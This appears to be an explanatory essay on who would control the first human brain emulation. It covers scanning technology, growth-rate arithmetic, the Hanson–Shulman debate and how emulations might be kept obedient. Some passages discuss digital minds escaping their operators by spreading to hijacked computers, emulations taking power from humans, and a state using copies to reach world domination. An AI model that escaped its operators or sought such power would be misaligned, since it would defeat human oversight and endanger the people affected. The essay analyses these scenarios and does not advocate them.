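# Who would control the first uploaded mind, and how power would be divided among early emulations

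## What is a brain emulation, and who could make the first one?

A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The idea comes from neuroscience and computing, but it also interests economists and philosophers because a program, unlike a person in a body, can be copied, sped up, returned to an earlier state or erased by whoever holds it. Some writers think that whoever controls the first human emulation could use these properties to gain power over everyone else. Others expect the emulation to have its own aims, rival power seekers to bargain, or markets to spread the gains.

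*If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives an early account of how to make a brain emulation. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as cells and the synapses that join them, change in response to signals. They would then take one brain apart, record each unit with its state and connections, and rebuild the whole in software. If each unit is modeled well enough, the complete model should produce the same sort of outputs as the original brain when given the same inputs. Researchers would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

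*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

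The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks a good enough emulation would almost certainly be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. He leans towards that view of consciousness, but grants that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Who would hold power depends on what emulations can do, whether or not they are conscious.

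### Why the first scans would probably destroy the brain

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building and running the model. Recording requires a living brain, while current methods of mapping require a dead one. To map a brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, which is a wiring diagram of every neuron and synapse.

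Scanners that work from outside the skull, such as MRI machines, cover the whole living brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Chalmers describes two gentler routes. In the first, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. The second uses much finer brain imaging, which leaves the original unharmed. Chalmers did not foresee any technology for the second arriving soon, and Zanichelli and colleagues still find non-invasive methods too coarse. Dead tissue also has a practical advantage because a laboratory can work on it for as long as it likes.

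So the first scan would most likely be destructive, and the volunteer would die. People dispute whether the volunteer would live on as the emulation, and that dispute bears on the emulation's loyalties. Destructive scanning also has a technical drawback. Researchers would like recordings of the same brain at work to show how its cells behave, but in humans they can get these only from tiny regions during clinical procedures. They would have to infer the rest of the brain's behaviour from its anatomy, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

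### What a program allows that a body does not

Copying is the simplest thing to do with an emulation. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied. The copy doesn't have to grow up or go to law school, and she can take clients as soon as someone supplies a computer to run her on.

An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson gives the example of an emulation running about 260 times as fast as a human brain. It would experience about 260 days in one calendar day, enough to learn a new field before its human colleagues returned to work the next morning. The figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it rests on assumptions about computers that nobody has built.

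An operator can also save an emulation's state and later replace the running emulation with that saved version, which is called a reset. If an emulated engineer decides on Tuesday afternoon to refuse a project, the operator can load the file saved that morning, and the restored engineer will never have thought of refusing. Saved states can also benefit the emulation by protecting it against accidents.

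Deletion ends a running copy. A manager might start a copy of an accountant to check one set of books, then delete it an hour later. Other copies of the accountant would keep running and might never learn of the deletion.

Anyone who has the file and a machine to run it on has all of these powers, whether or not they are the legal owner. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up working as slaves, and that torturing an emulated mind could leave no physical evidence.

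### Five parties and three cases

It is easy to talk about "the" owner of the first emulation as if one person would hold all the power there was to hold. At least five parties could have different interests:

- The original is the person whose brain goes into the scanner.
- The emulation is the program that results. It remembers being the original, but from its first moment it has a situation of its own.
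- The sponsor is the person, company or state that pays for the emulation and claims to own it.
- The operator has working control of the computers. A sponsor who rents space in a data centre is not the operator, and neither is a chief executive who does not know the passwords.
- The state decides whether the law treats the emulation as a person or as property, and can send police to the data centre. It may also be the sponsor.

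Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves its subject, Dave, alive. BioDave, the original, and DigiDave, the emulation, could then both claim Dave's house and friends, and most people would give them to BioDave. A destructive scan removes this rival claim, but also the one human who might have had personal reasons to look after the emulation.

Three cases cover most of what writers have in mind, and the later arguments come out differently in each.

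In the first case, a founder scans himself. He is both the original and the sponsor, so he has the best possible reason to expect the emulation to share his aims. But after a destructive scan, he no longer exists outside the machine. His emulation wakes up on computers run by his employees, who become the operators.

In the second case, a sponsor hires a volunteer. The two can bargain beforehand about pay, copies, and resets. The emulation will remember what the original signed but may not feel bound by it.

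The third case is a sponsor who runs the preserved brain of someone dead. This person made no agreement with the sponsor, and may have died decades before anyone could say what running a brain would involve. Brain preservation is an active area of research. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), a survey of attempts to keep a mind going after death, includes freezing brains in liquid nitrogen. A preserved brain comes with no recording of its activity in life unless someone made one, so this case depends most on the unsolved step from anatomy to behaviour.

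### How far the technology has come

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's video showed a flickering picture of the fly's brain next to a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined parts that other groups had already published. The brain was a model of about 140,000 highly simplified neurons and some 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. The body was a physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world (sugar on a leg, dust on an antenna) activated the matching sensory neurons, the activity spread through the brain model, and the software read a handful of output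 neurons. These signalled commands such as "turn" or "groom" to controllers that could already move the legs. The engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Activity in the visual system was "somewhat decorative", with little effect on what the fly did. Learning, lasting changes in the connections, hormones and inner states such as hunger were largely missing.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and leave the behaviour shown in the video much the same. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) made a related point by experiment. The team took the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, and fed it signals from a virtual fly's body through random connections. They then trained a separate network to turn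 the worm's motor activity into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked like a real one, even though worms have no legs and the team called the model "biologically meaningless".

That experiment, by Brunton and colleagues, shows that lifelike movement is very weak evidence of a faithful copy. It does not show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing. Earlier studies had tied Eon's output neurons to particular behaviours, and the underlying brain model had already predicted, without a body, which neurons respond to taste and touch. In The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network might do as well in Eon's setup, and Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation,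 wants tests of the circuits inside the model as well as its outputs. A buyer of a supposed human emulation would need such tests even more, since a program can talk convincingly without being a copy of the person.

The missing features matter for power as well as for biology. Zanichelli, Shiu and three colleagues set a minimum standard for an emulation, which includes connections that grow and disappear with experience. Without those, an emulated lawyer could not remember a client she met that morning. No existing model of any animal scores well on all of their measures, and nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously.

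Maps of the nervous system are improving faster than models of it. Eon's connectome covered only the brain, and Andregg told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Two newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into movement. One, of a male fly, covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The other, of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. It suggests that local loops between each body part and the nerve cord drive most actions, while the brain's cognitive regions act more like supervisors, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*. If human bodies work at all similarly, a scan of the head alone may leave out something important.

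The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

Emulating even a mouse brain is far off. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of $200 to $300 million to image a mouse brain and a further $7 to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better software has since made checking much cheaper, so the second figure is probably too high now. Eon aims to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, according to Untapped Ventures, an investment firm that backs the company. That looks very hard to do, since researchers quoted in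 the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect the map alone to take 10 to 15 years. Faster AI would help with tracing, but the key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identify experimental data as the bottleneck, rather than algorithms or hardware. A wiring map may also not be enough. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, and models of it can reproduce some behaviours, but Davy Deng of the McGovern Institute notes that nobody has managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human brain will probably take a few decades.

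### Who pays for the work now

The closest equivalents to sponsors today are the funders of brain maps and the investors in a few companies. Governments and charities have funded most of the mapping. FlyWire, the project that produced the connectome Eon used, lists the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation, Britain's Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust among its funders, along with Google, Amazon and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Google also worked on the male fly map with Janelia, a campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, as Januszewski and Jain describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026). None of this money was meant to produce a human emulation. But Google and Amazon own some of the world's largest data centres, so either could become an operator without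 being a sponsor.

States have spent more before. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, had roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to a guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report.

Private money is arriving too, some of it from very rich individuals. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for a "digital twin" of the human brain at Stanford. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. Since the scans are non-invasive and the model draws on many brains, the model will not be an emulation of anyone. Untapped Ventures has invested in Eon, which does want to emulate people. Eon's chief scientist, Aurelia Song, also leads Nectome, a company that studies how brains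 physically form memories, and Hanson is one of its advisers.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Much of their work is public, which is how a small company was able to assemble its fly emulation from other laboratories' maps and models. If that openness lasts, the sponsor of the first human emulation may have paid for only the last part of the science. Competitors could then start from nearly the same place, except that they could not download the scan of the particular person emulated.

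## How could control of the first emulation become power over everyone else?

If competitors can start from nearly the same place, the sponsor of the first emulation has to gain its advantage before they catch up. The argument that the sponsor could gain enough to dominate everyone else has five steps, each with its own assumptions.

1. A sponsor obtains one working emulation. It must be able and willing to do skilled work, and running it must cost less than paying a person to do the same job.
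2. The operator runs many copies, or a few very fast ones. For this the sponsor needs hardware that it can buy, rent or seize.
3. The sponsor spends the copies' earnings on more hardware and sets some copies to research, especially research into cheaper emulations. That speeds up growth only if skilled labour was the thing in short supply, and not land, electricity or building permits.
4. The sponsor's lead widens. It must grow faster than rivals can copy what it has done.
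5. The sponsor turns the lead into economic, political or military dominance. This assumes that nobody able to stop it (the state, the operator's staff, a rival with nuclear weapons, the emulation itself) does so in time.

### From one emulation to a workforce

If the sponsor has enough hardware to run 10,000 emulations at human speed, it could instead run 100 at a hundred times human speed, or ten at a thousand times. Each arrangement yields 10,000 years of thought per calendar year. Ten thousand copies can serve ten thousand clients at once, but a small, fast team is better for jobs in which each stage depends on the one before, such as designing a computer chip. Ten engineers running at a thousand times human speed would finish a decade of work in under four days.

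It is optimistic to assume that a sponsor can trade copies for speed at a constant rate. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that newer computers gain power mostly by adding parallel processors, which speed up only the parts of a task that can be split among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If 99 percent of an emulation's computing could run in parallel, 10,000 processors would run it only about 99 times as fast as one processor would. Separate copies don't have to wait for one another, so a sponsor may be able to run many emulations long before it can run fast ones.

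Nobody knows how much hardware an emulation needs. Sotala cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second to run one at human speed. If the low figure is right, machines that could run 10,000 emulations at human speed could run only one, at a thousandth of that speed, if the high figure is right instead. The hardware requirement also affects whether an emulation could escape its operator by spreading to hijacked computers. Sotala calculates that a digital mind needing only 10¹³ operations per second might run 12,000 copies of itself that way, but the same computers couldn't run even one emulation at human speed if it needed 10¹⁸. The first emulation would probably need a large data centre, so it could not easily escape its operator.

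### What a head start is worth

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains why growth might become very fast. Factories can already double the stock of machines in a few weeks to a few months. But people take decades to raise and train, and more machines are little use without more people to work with them. If factories could also make workers, in the form of computers running emulations, the whole economy could grow at roughly the factories' pace.

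Economists call this an AK model, after the formula Y = AK. Output (Y) is a constant (A) times capital (K), so each extra machine adds as much as the one before. If an owner reinvests a share s of output and the machines wear out at a rate d, the owner's capital grows at a steady rate of sA − d. Hanson thinks this could let the economy double every month or so, compared with about every fifteen years now.

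If a sponsor's output doubles every D months and it starts L months before its rivals, its size relative to theirs grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before they begin. A six-month lead multiplies its relative size by 64 at Hanson's one-month doubling time, but by only about 1.02 at today's growth rate.

| Output doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
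| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| year | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 15 years | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The sponsor's starting resources matter as well. If output doubles every month, a large state with a short lead is far more dangerous than a small company with a longer one. A company producing $1 billion a year would reach a rate of $64 billion a year after six months, but it would need almost 17 months to match the world economy of about $100 trillion. A state that began with a quarter of world output would overtake the rest of the world combined in under two months.

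The formula gives a one-off gain, because the ratio stops changing once rivals start doubling at the same rate. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this point about countries. For the lead to keep widening, growth has to keep accelerating, so that the leader is always growing faster than its rivals. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this possibility for AI and concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

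Leaks shrink L. If the leader doubles in size every month, and a rival steals the emulation software after two months instead of matching it after six, the leader's gain falls from 64 times to four. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that spies work at ordinary human speed, so a leader progressing at a hundred times the normal pace could get far ahead while they copied its files. That's true, but a rival that stays two months behind a leader doubling monthly is far from helpless, because it is still a quarter of the leader's size.

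The sponsor also has to buy chips and electricity from suppliers. Rivals can bid for the same hardware, and a chip maker that knows what its product is worth can charge accordingly. Much of the gain from growth then goes to these suppliers, or to rivals who own shares in them. The sponsor could avoid this by building its own chip factories, but would lose time.

### Could output double every month?

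The results in the table depend mostly on the one-month doubling time. Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan found this the hardest part of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on emulations, to believe. Caplan's review on Bet On It, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, calls it Hanson's "single craziest claim" and quotes his two arguments for it. One is about 3D printers, some of which can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could still reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. If they did, output would double about every seven and a half years, and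 a six-month lead would amount to 5 percent growth.

Hanson's other argument is historical. By his figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every fifteen years since industry took over. Caplan thinks this pattern is far too weak to support an extraordinary prediction. The pattern is also imprecise. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 at the first change and about 67 at the second, so dividing fifteen years by those factors gives a new doubling time between three weeks and nearly three months. If the economy doubles every three months, a six-month lead allows fourfold growth instead of 64-fold.

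Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same argument about bottlenecks could have been used to rule out farming or industry. He argued that people eventually overcame those obstacles, and would have a strong reason to do so again if it might let a city or nation dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. But an AK model alone doesn't determine how fast. According to a technical note on catch-up growth from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, that also depends on, among other things, how much people invest, how quickly machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

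Even if Hanson is right, the first sponsor's lead may not bring 64-fold growth in six months, because that figure assumes monthly doubling from the start. He expects the world economy to take up to five years to reach that rate, by which time many firms would be running emulations. A single project with one emulation and a rented data centre would not grow that fast at first.

### The 2008 exchange between Hanson and Shulman

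In November 2008, Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman argued about how large the first team's lead would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Hanson and Shulman's posts and comments ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway takeoff).

"Emulations Go Foom", a post by Hanson, argues that nobody could raise a trillion dollars for an emulation project with a 1 percent chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once an attempt cost less than a billion. Most would fail. When one succeeded, money would pour into its competitors, who wouldn't have to start over, since Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. He found it hard to see how the leader could be "much more than a year ahead". The leader would still have to make the emulation cheap, mostly through thousands of small improvements, then get regulators and customers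 to accept it. Another team might be the first to sell emulations, and yet another the first to sell them cheaply. The winner could earn trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson didn't expect anyone to take over the world.

If output doubles monthly, it grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year, as the table shows. Hanson's two positions are therefore consistent only if the fast growth comes after the leader has lost most of its lead. He describes roughly this sequence, with the first year spent cutting costs and finding customers.

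Shulman thought the leader would use that time differently. He didn't estimate how long the lead would last, but remarked that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. In his reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, the important moment comes when running an emulated engineer costs the project less than hiring a human one. Until then, a few thousand people of mixed ability have been improving the software. Afterwards, the project can use as many copies of its best engineer as its hardware can run.

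He puts this in terms of three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. The hardware is h, and the efficiency, e, is how many emulated researchers one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

since h × e is the number of researchers at work. What happens next depends on how much each advance in knowledge improves efficiency. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If efficiency rises faster than that, growth accelerates until the project runs into some other limit. If it levels off, because the easy improvements have gone, knowledge just piles up at a constant rate and nothing explodes. Shulman expected enough hardware to produce an explosion. Hanson expected the early gains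 to be large (several orders of magnitude) and the later ones hard to find. Nobody has an emulation to measure, so nobody knows which of them is right.

Hanson also objected that being rich doesn't make someone better at getting richer. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had suggested that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson replied that the leader would bear the market price too, as an opportunity cost. If an emulated engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and the sponsor could rent her out for $200,000, keeping her in the laboratory costs the sponsor $200,000 in lost rent, the same as anyone else would pay to rent her. The economist James Miller, who also took part, added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up.

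Shulman replied that this holds only once there is a market. While the sponsor alone knows how to make cheap emulations, nobody else can rent the engineer, and offering her for rent might give the secret away. A sponsor interested only in profit could do better by waiting and improving the product. This seems right as long as the secret holds. But the millions of copies Shulman has in mind would be difficult to keep secret, because they would take up a large share of a country's server farms. He suggests ways for a private project to get hardware quietly, such as selling games and music online without revealing who made them, or approaching a few dozen billionaires. He also says that a government that found out would use national security law to take the technology. His argument therefore points to a state, rather than a company, as likely to gain a decisive lead, meaning one large enough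 to let it dominate all rivals if it chooses.

### From a lead to dominance

In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman describes how a state might use emulations to take over the world. A country with much of the world's computing hardware scans a few loyal experts and fills its server farms with copies of them. Some copies run military robots and others watch the population, which makes rebellion hopeless. Foreign powers don't attack because that would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Meanwhile, copies working at a thousand or a million times human speed improve the technology, build new infrastructure within days, and extend the state's control to the rest of the planet. The result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that can prevent any challenge to itself. The scenario depends on the copies continuing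 to share the state's aims.

The path from controlling the first emulation to power over everyone else is weakest where it depends on physical infrastructure. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could design a factory in an afternoon, but the concrete would still take days to set. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will automate physical work later and more slowly than thinking, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. Emulations that needed robots would face the same obstacles. Until the robots existed, a state that controlled the emulations would have brilliant advisers and planners but an army of ordinary size. It might gain power more quickly through work done entirely on computers, such as breaking into rivals' networks, persuading voters or making money on financial markets.

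Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, worries that the emulations themselves would gain power and that humans, including the sponsor, would lose control. His Scientific American article *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that if emulations can run on faster hardware and copy themselves, even one "could turn into a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". In Hanson's book, humans live on their investments in the emulation economy. Baum finds that too optimistic, because emulations that clever should find a way to take the income, and people without some sort of welfare would then die out. He also notes that if emulations all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson suggests, a few large bombs could destroy them. A sponsor whose power depended on a handful of data centres would be similarly vulnerable.

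The closest available evidence on whether early leads last is a model of AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Using AI more widely helps to improve it, better AI spreads further, and the extra income pays for hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations, drawing the strength of each effect at random from a wide range.

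In about a fifth of the simulations, the gap was on course to close regardless of the length of the head start. With a three-month head start and capital that moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, the leader ended up at least 100 times as rich as the follower in 46 percent of runs. Extending the head start to two years raised that only to 62 percent. The length of the lead therefore mattered less than whether the leader's advantage helped it get further ahead. In 96 percent of the hundredfold cases, better technology directly sped up further improvement, much as emulated researchers would in Shulman's argument. In most of the remaining cases, the leader's income let it build computing capacity faster than the follower could.

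Those percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He let the feedback from technology to itself vary from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five draws out of eight. The gap also grows much more slowly in the simulations than in Hanson's arithmetic. With positive feedback, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, while a sponsor that doubled monthly as its rivals stood still would have one in under seven months. Ten years would give rivals time to respond, but responding might not help. Once the leader was five times as rich, moderately strong restrictions on its chips and supply chains prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6 percent of the cases with positive feedback, compared with 68 percent of the other cases.

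The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it reliably does its job. A faithful emulation would fit the first assumption quite well, at least for desk work, but an emulated person might not fit the second at all.

### If AI does the work first

Hanson's 2008 post and Shulman's argument both assumed a world with emulations and no other machine intelligence. Emulations would be the first cheap substitute for skilled labour in that world, but this now looks very unlikely. AI already does much of the programming and research that they imagined emulations doing, while the Allen Institute puts a human emulation a few decades away. Hanson's view has moved in this direction. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him naming an economy dominated by AI as the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, perhaps in the form of emulations "but perhaps also in more alien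 forms".

This removes most of the economic reason to expect a takeover by the first sponsor. The formula 2^(L/D) assumes that rivals don't grow. If AI lets them double every R months, the sponsor's relative gain is 2^(L/D − L/R). Suppose AI lets everyone double once a year, and emulations let their sponsor double every ten months. A six-month lead then gives the sponsor a relative gain of about 7 percent. If emulations add nothing to what AI can do, D equals R and the lead gives no relative gain.

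Emulations would probably also be expensive workers, because an emulation has to reproduce all of the biology, while the designers of an AI can leave out whatever the job doesn't need. Sotala collected estimates for human-level AI that run up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the lowest figure for an emulation. These numbers are guesses, but the gap is so wide that the owner of a data centre would probably earn more by filling it with AI, so Hanson's point about opportunity cost applies here too. However, an operator who didn't care about profit could use data centres built for AI to run a great many copies of an emulation from the first day.

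The controller of an emulation would still have a particular person's mind. Sotala notes that the law might treat an upload as the same person as the original. A founder could then keep and vote his shares after a destructive scan, and his staff might continue to take his orders. An emulation might also know its original's passwords, or state secrets. A hostile operator could question a thousand copies, each in a different way, and none would know what the others had revealed. A ruler who didn't trust AI, or the people in charge of it, might want copies of one trusted aide to watch over both. None of this requires the economy to double every month. This is power over existing institutions, so it is worth most to someone who already runs one.

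Eon Systems presents its work as a response to AI rather than a competitor to it. Its web page is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. But Eon is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Its seed round was $3.5 million, according to Untapped Ventures. Sytsma cites a figure of $102.6 billion for companies' spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, which is about $3.5 million every four and a half minutes.

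The AI companies, and the states that could commandeer their computers, have the money and hardware for a human emulation and the software to help trace a brain. Their AI already gives them cheap labour, so they would have little reason to make an emulation for that. But a founder might pay for one to outlive his body, and a government might pay for one so that a human it trusted could keep up with its AI. If a charity or a small company like Eon sponsored the first emulation instead, it would probably still have to rent the computers from one of these companies or states. The biggest AI companies and states are therefore the most likely to run the first human emulation, and quite possibly to sponsor it, and it would add to the power they already had.

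## Could a sponsor keep an emulation obedient?

An emulation adds to its sponsor's power only while it does what the sponsor wants. In the summer of 2016, Hanson and Caplan argued on their blogs about how much choice emulations would have. Caplan expected most emulations to be slaves in effect, with little personality of their own. Hanson expected forced labour in a few parts of the economy, but thought it would work badly in most of the jobs emulations would do. Both were describing a mature economy full of emulations, so some of their arguments lead to different conclusions for a sponsor who has the only one.

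### Caplan's case for obedience

Caplan first argues that neither people nor their laws would treat emulations as human. He reasons that empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other, and that people feel a little of it for other large mammals but would feel very little for software. Mark Bahner, who commented on the post, thought people would almost certainly regard emulations as human, both morally and legally. Nobody can yet check who is right, but legal rights for emulations would undercut the rest of Caplan's argument.

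If Caplan is right, humans would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they would follow their own interests and could enslave the copies. They could also choose people with docile personalities. In his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan describes the ideal candidates as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". A sponsor would need to find only one such person, since it could copy the emulation.

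Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is that the employer doesn't know what she can do. In his rejoinder to Hanson, also on Econlib (2016), he argues that a master who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. Harsh quotas are therefore wasteful unless the master knows what each slave can manage. With emulations, a master could find out by starting a few dozen copies of an engineer, giving them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and recording the results. He could then demand as much from every other copy, on pain of torture.

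Caplan sees little reason for this control to loosen. As the number of emulations grew, treating them well would cost more and more, and owners who did so would have to compete with owners who didn't. Workers bred for docility, as farm animals are, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion. A sponsor with the only emulation would face less competitive pressure, so it could treat the emulation kindly, though it wouldn't have to.

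Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he would welcome all this. Threats should work whether or not emulations are conscious, as long as an emulation reacts to them as its original would.

### Resetting a whole community

An emulation experiences whatever its virtual environment presents, so whoever programs that environment has almost unlimited power over it, a kind of control no slave owner has ever had. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, imagines a community of emulations whose ruler has abolished their rights and wants to rule permanently. The ruler reprograms the environment so that, if anyone else is about to take power, the software blocks the action or returns the whole community to an earlier state. A change in the dominant religion could also trigger a reset.

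Nobody in the community has to age or die, so this could last as long as the computers do. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the server, but if it were far out in space, there might be nobody close enough to do it. Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, but adds that the same software could protect people by undoing any attempt to set up a dictatorship.

A sponsor could run a laboratory of a hundred emulations at a thousand times human speed and reset them whenever they start to talk about refusing work. Resetting them by a year would set the sponsor back less than nine hours on the calendar. The sponsor could keep their written results, but would lose the skill and judgement they had built up that year. The reset emulations may well decide to refuse again unless something in their situation changes.

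The software also has to detect the change. It can easily check who holds an office, but would have much more trouble noticing that a hundred engineers had quietly stopped trying. Karnofsky's ruler mainly wants things to stay as they are, so he can reset anything that looks suspicious, but a sponsor that wants discoveries has to let its researchers change their minds. The sponsor also has to trust the programmers who write the reset conditions, and they work for the operator.

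### What the first volunteers would expect

Hanson first replies, on Overcoming Bias, that because the first scans would be destructive, either the first people scanned think of emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, he describes the likely volunteers as people with high incomes, at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. People like that have a lot to lose and could hold out for good terms.

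This is a good argument about who would volunteer, but it is less useful for predicting what happens to them next. The person the sponsor made promises to is dead by the time it has to keep them, so somebody else would have to enforce them. The argument also doesn't cover emulations made from the preserved brains of people already dead. Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery might change, and that if slavery were legal, a single productive slave could be copied to fill a whole sector. So his case rests mostly on which treatment gets the best work out of people.

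In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that docility makes people more productive. He says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name some who are. Personality researchers treat docility as part of passivity, which goes with being agreeable but also with being neurotic and less open to new ideas. Neurotic people tend to be less productive. Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers valued docility itself, but he did find that buyers in the American South paid more for a slave with a guarantee against running away, which seems fairly close to paying for docility.

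Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers. He notes on Overcoming Bias that employees now put up with more open ranking and dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week. An obedient workaholic is therefore well within the human range. Caplan goes much further, expecting emulations that never disagree with each other and mind nothing except disappointing their masters.

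The two economists agree that much depends on who gets copied. The first sponsor would have fewer people to choose from than either of them assumes, because it would need someone worth copying who is already dead or willing to die. A founder who scans himself has no choice of whom to copy, and company founders are not generally thought of as obedient.

### When forced labour pays

Hanson separates three things that a person can own or lose: control over their pain, over their actions and over their income. A slave is someone for whom another person owns all three. Owners have used these rights in different ways, which he sorts into four packages:

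- Under *full control*, the owner dictates the worker's actions and uses pain, or the threat of it, to enforce them. Hanson's examples include rowing a galley, mining silver and picking cotton. An emulation might process insurance claims to a quota on the same terms.
- Under *mixed control*, the worker decides how to do the job, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves, in complex jobs, and where slaves had better chances of sabotage or escape. Some saved enough to buy their freedom. An emulated engineer might keep a share of what her designs earned.
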